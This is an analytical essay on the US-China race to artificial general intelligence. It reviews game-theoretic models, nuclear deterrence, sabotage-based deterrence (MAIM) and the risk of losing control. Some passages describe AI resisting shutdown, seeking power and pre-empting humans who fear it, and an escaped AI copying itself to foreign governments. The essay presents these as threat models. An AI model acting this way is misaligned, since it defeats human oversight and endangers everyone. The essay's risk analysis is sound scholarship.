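Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of AI development, and exactly one of them gets artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Coming first is worth V₁ and coming second is worth V₂. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of coming first is x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents catastrophic risk.

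Each country then does best to accelerate, whatever the other does, if (0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) > c. The left side is the expected benefit of accelerating while the other country is cautious. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is 0.25. The benefit is (0.5 − 0.25)(100 − 20) = 20. If c is 10, the countries are in a Prisoners' Dilemma. If c is 30, they are in a coordination game, in which neither wants to accelerate if the other is cautious.

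Abraham and colleagues leave out positional concern, but it is easy to add with Grieco's formula, which multiplies the gap between first and second place by (1 + 2k) and leaves the shared cost unchanged. In the example with c at 30, any k above 0.25 turns the coordination game back into a Prisoners' Dilemma.

Even in the coordination game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. It adds no risk by doing so, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if two racers were more dangerous than one. They assume that both governments assess the risks and benefits in the same way. They also assume that the country that comes second still benefits, because it can adopt the technology, so their model excludes conquest by the winner.

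In another version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and they earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if a cautious pace brings better returns before AGI and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. When the benefit of accelerating exceeds the shared loss, restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer, because the countries have fewer of those returns left to lose. Threats to punish cheating can help, but only if each country can detect it.

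Root (2026) later modelled the same rivalry for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, with sabotage as an option. In his simplest game, the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. But cooperation can become possible when he includes existential risks that accumulate.

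*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, asks how high the risk must be for a mutual pause to hold. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who claims that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but if the warnings about superintelligence are right, building it is the same as using it. A country that had kept its promise to pause would then have no way to retaliate.

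In the essay's model, a pause is stable if the chance of catastrophe exceeds the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the chance must exceed 50 per cent, which is close to Ash's figure. If it is nine times as bad, the chance must exceed only 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, only 1 per cent. The harm of losing does not affect this threshold, because a state whose rival has paused is deciding only whether to gamble on winning.

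But a state that fears losing more still needs better verification before it will join the same agreement to pause. Suppose, under the essay's assumptions, that there is a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe 20 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state does best to honour the pause as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly racing is below 55 per cent. If losing is five times as bad, that chance must be below 29 per cent.

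Like Abraham and colleagues, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that a second racer adds no risk, because only the winner's AI can cause the catastrophe. In a reply to readers, its author notes that if a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause the catastrophe, restraint could become the only stable outcome over a range of high risks. Restraint is also the only stable outcome for the two states with k = 0 in the illustration above.

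### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion, that in a race already under way the size of a shared catastrophe has no deterrent effect. His model draws on real options theory, which economists use to study when to make an investment that cannot be reversed. Usually, more danger is a reason to wait. In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. With X again standing for the shared loss, their payoffs are:

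Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)X − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)X

Here V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, I is the leader's investment, and S is the follower's share of the benefits, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)X, is in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following.

Suppose π is 0.8, X is 1,000, I is 50 and S is 0. Leading is better than following if V exceeds 62.5, but it has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds 312.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If V is 200, the leader expects to lose 90 and the follower expects to lose 200, so each would rather lead even though both expect to lose. Raising X to 10,000 leaves the lower limit at 62.5 but raises the upper limit to 2,562.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region without reducing the incentive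 to lead.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the threat of destruction gives it a reason to wait. Waiting does not protect a state in the same way if its rival is about to deploy AGI that could destroy everyone.

The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy AGI. Each state in Tan's model compares deploying AGI with letting its rival deploy it, and neither considers an outcome in which nobody does. In the example, that outcome would be worth 0, much better than −90, so a state confident that its rival would wait should wait as well. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race has already begun, and he accepts that reliable monitoring could let the leader slow down while its rival was still far from deployment. His model describes how two states can get stuck in the worse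 outcome of a coordination game, but it does not show that the scale of a catastrophe never matters.

This result does not require concern for relative gains, because Tan's states care only about their own payoffs. Adding that concern would make the situation worse. With V at 200, the leader ends up 110 ahead of the follower, so under Grieco's formula a state with k above about 0.82 would deploy even if it knew its rival would wait.

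Tan also considers states that trust their own safety work more than their rival's. This trust raises the value each state places on leading by X times the difference it sees between the two chances of safe AGI. If a state believes that its own AGI would be safe with a probability of 0.8 and its rival's with 0.7, an X of 1,000 adds 100 to the value of leading. To such a state, racing seems to reduce the risk, so a greater fear of catastrophe makes it race faster. Both governments can believe this about each other, although at most one can be right. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

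Tan proposes two ways to change them. The first is to make the leader deposit a large sum, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2X to match the full loss to both states, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that when X is global ruin. The second is to share the benefits. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 44 per cent of them would remove the suicide region, and an equal split would remove all incentive to go first. Grieco proposed the same remedy for unequal deals, but it faces the commitment problem in Powell's model, since nobody could make a state with a decisive strategic advantage share.

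### Could domination be as bad as extinction?

An article on the same argument from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues instead that states will race even at a high risk of catastrophe because they see guaranteed defeat as worse. Tan's equations do not require this. When S is 0, a follower whose rival succeeds gains and loses nothing, so defeat in the model is far better than ruin. Real governments may or may not rank defeat below ruin, but in the illustration above, one that did would ignore the risk of catastrophe rather than weigh it.

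Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. They liken this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and contrast it with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project. When scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Compton would accept a chance of no more than three in a million.

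These two levels of tolerance imply very different judgements of how bad the catastrophe is relative to victory. For a state whose rival is holding back, a 10 per cent risk is worth taking only if the catastrophe is less than nine times as bad as victory is good. If Compton's limit were a break-even point of the same kind, the catastrophe would be more than 300,000 times as bad as victory is good.

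Officials can accept a 20 per cent risk without believing the slogan's literal meaning, that defeat is worse than death. In the illustration, the state with k = 0.25 accepts that risk even though it regards extinction as almost seven times as bad as defeat. Cold War governments that risked nuclear war to avoid losing likewise showed only that they preferred a chance of disaster to a defeat they thought much more likely.

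For leaders, extinction might not be much worse than defeat, since a victorious rival could remove, imprison or kill them. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* suggests that the winner's political enemies would probably suffer most in the short term. The same reader notes that a leader might hope superintelligence would greatly extend their life, which would make winning worth more to the leader than to the state. In the original illustration, a leader who thought extinction twice as bad as defeat would race, while citizens who thought it twenty times as bad would want to hold back, even though none of them cared about relative gains.

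Most citizens would have more to lose from extinction than from defeat. A conquered people can keep their lives, families and much of their culture, and may one day regain their independence. But if the conqueror means to exterminate them, D approaches X for everyone. Citizens might not benefit from victory either. Rendall and colleagues think it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could support enduring totalitarian rule, but also that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. If citizens expect less from victory than their leaders do, they have less reason to accept the risk of racing.

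Extinction would leave no later generations, while most forms of domination would leave people who could eventually live well. The same reader thinks that most humans in control of superintelligence would produce very good futures in the long run. That is speculative, and a regime with permanent control over surveillance and weapons might never need to improve. Domination could be as bad as extinction, or worse, if it kept people in misery forever. But most past tyrannies lasted decades at most, and extinction would be far worse than domination that short. The comparison therefore depends on whether a lead in AI could make domination permanent.

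## Could a lead in AI be turned into lasting domination?

Powell's condition, that a rival could exploit its lead without suffering unacceptable harm, is hard to meet when both sides have nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China can try to conquer the other today without risking its own cities. A lead in AI could bring domination only if it removed that risk.

### From faster research to a disarmed rival

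*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a well-known argument that a lead in AI could be turned into lasting domination. The argument begins with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. If this made research ten times as fast, a laboratory could make a decade of progress in a year.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

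The leader would then use its AI to design weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences, drones and highly destructive cyberweapons, but they think the leader's ability to keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else matters more. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", meaning superiority in everything short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent. Only a strategic monopoly would let the leader impose its will on a nuclear power on any issue.

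The argument has six steps, and most of them rest on assumptions about systems that do not yet exist.

| Step | Evidence so far | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One state automates AI research first | American companies lead by some months | The lead lasts until then |
| Research speeds up greatly | AI agents already do much of the engineering | Shortages of chips, energy or data do not cancel the gain |
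| The rival stays behind | Mixed | Spying and imitation fail |
| The leader builds new weapons | Mixed | Factories and armed forces keep pace with the ideas |
| The weapons defeat a nuclear deterrent | None | The rival's countermeasures fail |
| The leader acts in time and keeps its position | None | The leader controls its AI and is willing to use it this way |

If each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have about a 26 per cent chance. A very large speed-up would make the later steps more likely, so people who expect one tend to find the entire argument plausible.

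Hendrycks and Khoja regard the last assumption, an intelligence recursion, as a plausible route to both domination and loss of control, because humans would barely supervise AI systems that were designing their own successors.

### Why a nuclear deterrent is hard to defeat

In his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon disputes the fifth step. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. It would still have those forces if AI made the American economy ten times larger.

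To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader in AI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could launch, or stop nearly every weapon afterwards. For a first strike to succeed, the leader would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles all at once. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. Fearon adds that no government could test such an operation realistically, so it would not know whether to trust the 99 per cent figure.

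A cyberattack on the rival's command systems might be quicker, but Fearon expects its effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The rival could also disconnect those systems from outside networks. It could counter missile defences with decoys, manoeuvring missiles or bombs smuggled into the attacker's territory. If AI could track missile submarines in the oceans, the great powers could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Fearon allows one exception, AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders or officers, but he considers it fanciful.

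Fearon's case is strong where a state's survival is at stake, although a leader with superintelligence might work faster than its rival could put countermeasures in place. The rival has the easier task because it can deter an attack if it is likely to save even a few weapons, and it can begin many countermeasures now without advanced AI.

Nuclear deterrence is weaker when the stakes are smaller. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and a state will not risk much for something it values little. He accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also warns that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could set off a costly and dangerous arms race.

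If Fearon is right, governments have less reason to fear a rival's AI, but just as much reason to fear AI that nobody controls. He says he has no considered view on AI that is itself a threat to security.

### Espionage, imitation and slow adoption

A rival may not stay behind for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's work on Soviet spying against the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even if security were as tight as it was at Los Alamos, the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak and competing teams would remain close behind. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

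A trained AI model could be easier to steal than a bomb because it is a set of files. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Developers can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation.

But a thief still needs chips to run the model and improve it. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the US share of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters at about 75 per cent as of May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If AI did most of the research, the country with more chips could in effect employ more researchers. Segal expects self-improving systems to widen the gap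 between leaders and followers.

Armed forces also adopt new systems slowly. A design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions before it has any military value. Graylin says the Pentagon can take more than a year to certify a model for sensitive work, and he cites reports that the Pentagon planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. A seven-month lead in the laboratory is worth little if the armed forces are nearly two years behind the laboratory. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer such delays, so China might field a slightly weaker model before the United States fields its better one.

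In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), former Pentagon official Colin Kahl questions the idea of a single lead in AI. He sees separate contests over the best models, computing infrastructure, the spread of each country's technology and standards abroad, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. The United States leads in models and has about 70 per cent of global computing power, while Chinese companies could gain ground by selling cheaper models and putting AI into factories. Kahl thinks the most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country ahead in different fields.

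Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, earlier counted at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy. Their description fits the present well, but would fit less well if AI became good enough to design chips, run factories and organise armies, because a lead in models might then produce a lead in everything else.

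### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI, a research group, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Most estimates from 2026 are lower. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models from any country had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Graylin puts the gap between the two countries at two to three months. Stanford's *AI Index* found that the top American model outperformed the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April.

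These figures measure different things. A difference of 2.7 per cent in a score does not translate directly into months, and it can look small because both models are near the top of the scale. Estimates in months also depend on the method. According to scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, matching a Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it biases the estimate one way or the other, so comparing smoothed trends is better.

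Such estimates also depend mostly on released models. A company that had automated its research might keep its best models for its own use, so the gap between released models could be misleading when the real gap mattered most.

### When a few months matter

Suppose country A fully automates its AI research seven months before country B. The next table shows A's lead, in months of progress at today's pace, under three scenarios. In the first, automation does not speed up research. In the second, it makes research ten times as fast for whichever country has it. The third is the same as the second, except that both countries reach a technical limit after 100 months' worth of progress.

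| Months after A automates | No speed-up | Tenfold speed-up | Tenfold speed-up, then a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 34 | 34 |
| 7 | 7 | 70 | 70 |
| 12 | 7 | 70 | 50 |
| 17 | 7 | 70 | 0 |

Without a speed-up, A has slightly better systems than B, much as American companies do today, but a speed-up would fit almost six years of progress into seven months. Both sides in the debate can therefore accept the same estimate of the current gap and draw opposite conclusions from it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise argues that the outcome depends on the gap in capabilities rather than on any single moment of reaching superintelligence.

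If progress reaches a limit, A's advantage is very large but temporary. A weapon that took six months to build could be ready while A was far ahead, but B would have caught up before A could finish one that took two years.

Stealing A's newest model might not help B for long. If B stole it after three months, A's lead would fall from 34 months to zero. But if B had so few chips that it could advance at only twice today's pace, A's lead would then grow by eight months of progress every month.

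To make a temporary lead last, A would have to use it to stop B from catching up. Delaney suggests that a leader could interfere with its rivals' AI projects while building up its economy and then its armed forces. Interfering in this way would be an attack on a nuclear power, and B might respond while its deterrent still worked.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the country that is behind to attack first. They argue that no great power would wait while a rival built something that could end its independence. They propose turning this danger into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each side would watch the other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any bid for superintelligence, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. If both sides expected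 sabotage, neither would gain much by starting such a bid.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state would act before its rival finished the project, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. It also notes that a state might sabotage a project because it feared either the rival's power or the rival's loss of control. A government need not decide which fear is greater, because here both lead to the same action.

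Critics doubt that governments could detect a dangerous project in time. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might hide data centres underground or spread the work across many sites, and that outsiders could misjudge a system's abilities even if they found it. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis sees a circular argument. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need information from those inspections to make a precise threat.

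Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that most laboratories have poor security. This is a good answer about finding the buildings but a less convincing one about learning what happens inside, because a data centre that runs automated research may look much like one that serves customers.

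The two sides also disagree about red lines, the acts that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully automated research by a huge fleet of AI systems as one. Abecassis objects that AI's contribution to research will increase smoothly, so a government could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, and that the final stage might go too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have that stage lasting months or years. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the power grid. But everyone would recognise an attack on a power grid as hostile, whereas AI research is a normal business activity.

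Sabotage may only delay a determined state. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the two countries slowed each other's progress but never halted it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that delay is also useful, and that a state that spends heavily on protecting its projects has less left for research.

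Escalation is the most serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, and Washington might then ignore China's threats. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections would reduce it. They are right that a frightened government might attack even if nobody had adopted their proposal, but openly preparing such attacks could also make them easier to order.

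Delaney sees about a 25 per cent chance that Chinese threats or attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out effective sabotage and, if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. China might instead let American companies go first and copy them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that sabotage would then work against China's own interests.

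### How much positional concern is warranted?

In the earlier illustration, the loser of the race was certain to be dominated, a loss of D. Suppose instead that a lead has only a 10 per cent chance of bringing domination, and that otherwise the loser loses a twentieth as much, through reduced trade and influence. The expected loss is then 0.145D, and the winner's expected gain shrinks to match. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as domination, a state facing a racing rival will itself race only if k, its positional concern, is above about 3.3, compared with about 0.06 in the earlier illustration.

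If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about what a lead could do, even a state that doesn't care about rank should fear losing, because it would be worse off in absolute terms. If Fearon is right, a government has reason to worry about Taiwan or its influence abroad, but those stakes would rarely justify adding to the risk of extinction. Kahl's account, in which each country leads in different fields, gives even less reason for alarm because the gaps partly cancel out. Grieco thought such balanced gains made cooperation possible.

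The weakest step in the case for lasting domination is the last, in which the leader must disarm a nuclear power that has had years to prepare. Moderate concern about which side is ahead therefore seems warranted, and greater concern would be if the gap in capabilities began to grow quickly or either side's nuclear forces became easier to find. A 10 per cent chance of domination would still justify spending heavily on protection against it.

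But governments act on their own estimates, which may be wrong. If leaders in the example put the chance of domination at 90 per cent when it was really 10 per cent, they would race at any k above about 0.11. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for stability than how close it actually is. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

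According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American officials came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that artificial general intelligence would arrive soon and suddenly and would give the first country to build it lasting dominance. They responded by restricting China's access to chips. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) criticises the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which sets "global dominance" as an aim. Even if Chinese officials doubt that superintelligence is possible, they might still prepare for an American attempt to dominate them.

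Making nuclear forces harder to destroy would ease these fears, whether or not they are justified, and so reduce the temptation to strike first or take risks with AI to keep up.

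## Does the risk of losing control make racing self-defeating?

A government can accept that superintelligence might escape human control and still want to build it first. It may expect a rival to be less careful, or believe that only a country far ahead can take the time to be careful. Critics answer that a race would create so much danger that even the likely winner would be better off without one.

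### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a prominent case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

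Aschenbrenner fears what a dictatorship would do with such a lead. Past dictators could fall because soldiers and police sometimes turned against them. A ruler with perfectly obedient robot forces and AI that could detect any citizen's disloyalty might never fall, and could conquer other countries. Aschenbrenner says his worry does not depend on America having the right values. He does not claim to know what those are, so he wants power to stay with societies that can notice and correct their mistakes.

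Aschenbrenner also regards a lead as a safety measure. Developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of their computing power to research on keeping AI under control. A country two years ahead could give up part of its lead to do this, but a country two months ahead would be too afraid of losing its place. He therefore considers a close race the most dangerous kind, and proposes pulling further ahead.

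He dismisses a safety treaty as fanciful. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, because the first country to break it could overpower the others. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. Washington would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on who could build it and how.

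Supporters of racing also argue that researchers may need advanced AI to learn how to control it, both as something to study and as a source of research labour. If so, slowing AI development would also slow the work that is supposed to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI* but reject its conclusion.

### Realists disagree about bidding for dominance

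Aschenbrenner recommends a race, but offensive realists would expect one even if nobody recommended it. In *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, Maurizio Tinnirello (2019) applies offensive realism, Mearsheimer's version of neorealism, to AI. He acknowledges that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, and he discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that it should be developed only for the benefit of all. An offensive realist would doubt that any state could rely on its rivals to follow that principle, and would expect states to seek dominance through AI despite the danger. This prediction could be correct even if seeking dominance were disastrous.

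Other realists doubt that seeking dominance is a good way to survive. *Testing the world order*, an article on Russian foreign policy, cites a reply to Mearsheimer by the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner, who distinguishes "between being a hegemon and bidding for hegemony". Most great powers survive, but most of those that bid for hegemony do not. A state should therefore ask whether bidding for hegemony would improve its chances of survival, not just whether it would be safe as a hegemon.

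AI could change Kirshner's calculation in either direction. Earlier bids for dominance failed partly because other states had time to form a coalition, and a sudden leap in AI might not give them that time. But a state that used AI to seek dominance would have to worry about the AI taking power from it, a risk that earlier bidders did not face with their weapons.

The worry about losing control of AI fits realism well. Rendall and colleagues note that the reasons for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble neorealist reasoning about states. An AI will usually be more likely to achieve its goals, whatever they are, if it survives and has more resources. They also describe a possible security dilemma between people and AI. People might try to shut down an AI they feared, and an AI that expected this might act first, even if both would have preferred to cooperate.

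An escaped AI could also exploit the rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send copies of itself to foreign governments that had little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. A realist who takes this possibility seriously would have to count uncontrolled AI as a potential great power, perhaps the strongest.

Fear of such a competitor does not necessarily lead to restraint. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that realists should expect states to eliminate threats to human survival, because no state can outlive humanity, and that their failure to do so is a problem for realism. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that a state may think removing a threat to humanity would expose the state itself to a more likely threat.

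In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China controls the result. A government that cared only about survival would go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20 per cent. If it put its own chance of losing control at 30 per cent, it would hold back. According to realism, the government should care about survival, but the theory does not provide either percentage.

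Current policy writing is just as divided. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Hal Brands, the editor of a 2026 collection on AI and geopolitics, holds that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". Mark Leonard, a contributor to the collection, expects AI to become a commodity, which would remove any benefit of being first.

### Why a decisive prize is also a dangerous one

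Katzke and Futerman assume, as supporters of racing do, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival. They argue that these same assumptions imply that a race is extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

The first danger is war. Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, Katzke and Futerman think a rival that was falling behind might attack before it was too late, perhaps with a limited strike it hoped would not escalate. They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of such an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but its data centres, energy use and staff would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might think it could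 still win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

Spying does not remove the problem. If China could steal American research, it would keep up and the United States would gain little by racing. If China could not, it would be more tempted to attack.

The evidence that a losing state would attack is limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were behind in AI regularly turned to direct military conflict. But PRIO reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, another contributor to Brands's collection, reviewed experiments and war games and found that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to lead to a pre-emptive attack. A losing state might therefore hesitate, but the leading state might become overconfident, and the race could make both sides angry.

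The second danger Katzke and Futerman describe is loss of control. They take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that it would be worse and more likely if AI could give one country a decisive military advantage. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it escaped. And a lead is most likely to be decisive if AI improves too quickly for rivals to react, which would also leave the owner little time to develop ways of controlling it.

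Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubled the speed of development, safety researchers would have only half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaced it. They add that tests for dangerous behaviour would lose much of their value, because such tests help only if developers can stop when the results are bad. This weakens the argument that faster progress in AI brings faster progress in safety. Researchers would get better systems sooner, but they would have less time to use them before facing something more dangerous.

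The third danger is concentrated power. A company, a project leader or part of the security services that controlled such a system could overpower the rest of the country, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States. The secrecy of a race would make this harder for the public to prevent.

If AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a system that escaped control would be devastating. But this assumption does not imply that the system would escape, since an AI could in principle be strong enough to defeat any army and still obey its owner. The argument about speed gives some reason to think it might escape, but someone who expected control to be technically easy could accept the assumption and still not be very worried.

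Even if AI were easy to control, the race would not be safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Better technical control would directly prevent only one of them, a takeover by AI with goals of its own. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines. Rendall and colleagues add that a race could encourage states to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system did. A state that was falling behind might find such a system especially attractive.

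### Is the race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, in which each side holds back if it trusts the other to do the same. In their illustration, the outcome is worth 10 to a state if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races.

These numbers illustrate Katzke and Futerman's conclusion but do not prove it. The dispute is largely about whether racing alone is worse than joint restraint, and Aschenbrenner would probably rank racing alone first. The danger of war supports Katzke and Futerman, because a state that held back would have good reason to attack a rival that raced. But their argument that racing pushes states to cut corners on safety applies much less when only one state is racing, so it lowers the value of racing together more than the value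 of racing alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum clarify where the ordering comes from by starting with a Prisoners' Dilemma and changing one payoff at a time. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to one of the two states.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoners' Dilemma |
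| Racing together is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoners' Dilemma |
| A lead may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing is never the worse choice |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

In this version, the danger of catastrophe makes racing together worse but does not change the game, because each state would still do better by racing whatever the other did. Doubts about whether a lead would be decisive only make racing alone and holding back together equally good. The situation becomes a trust dilemma in the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could reduce the risk of war and help both sides make AI safe. They say readers should focus on the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers, but the order depends on how large they judge these benefits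 to be.

The paper's premises could support a stronger argument. A state racing alone can also lose control of its AI, so the danger of catastrophe should lower the payoff for racing alone too. If that payoff fell from 4 to below 3 in the second row, the game would become a trust dilemma even without added benefits from cooperation.

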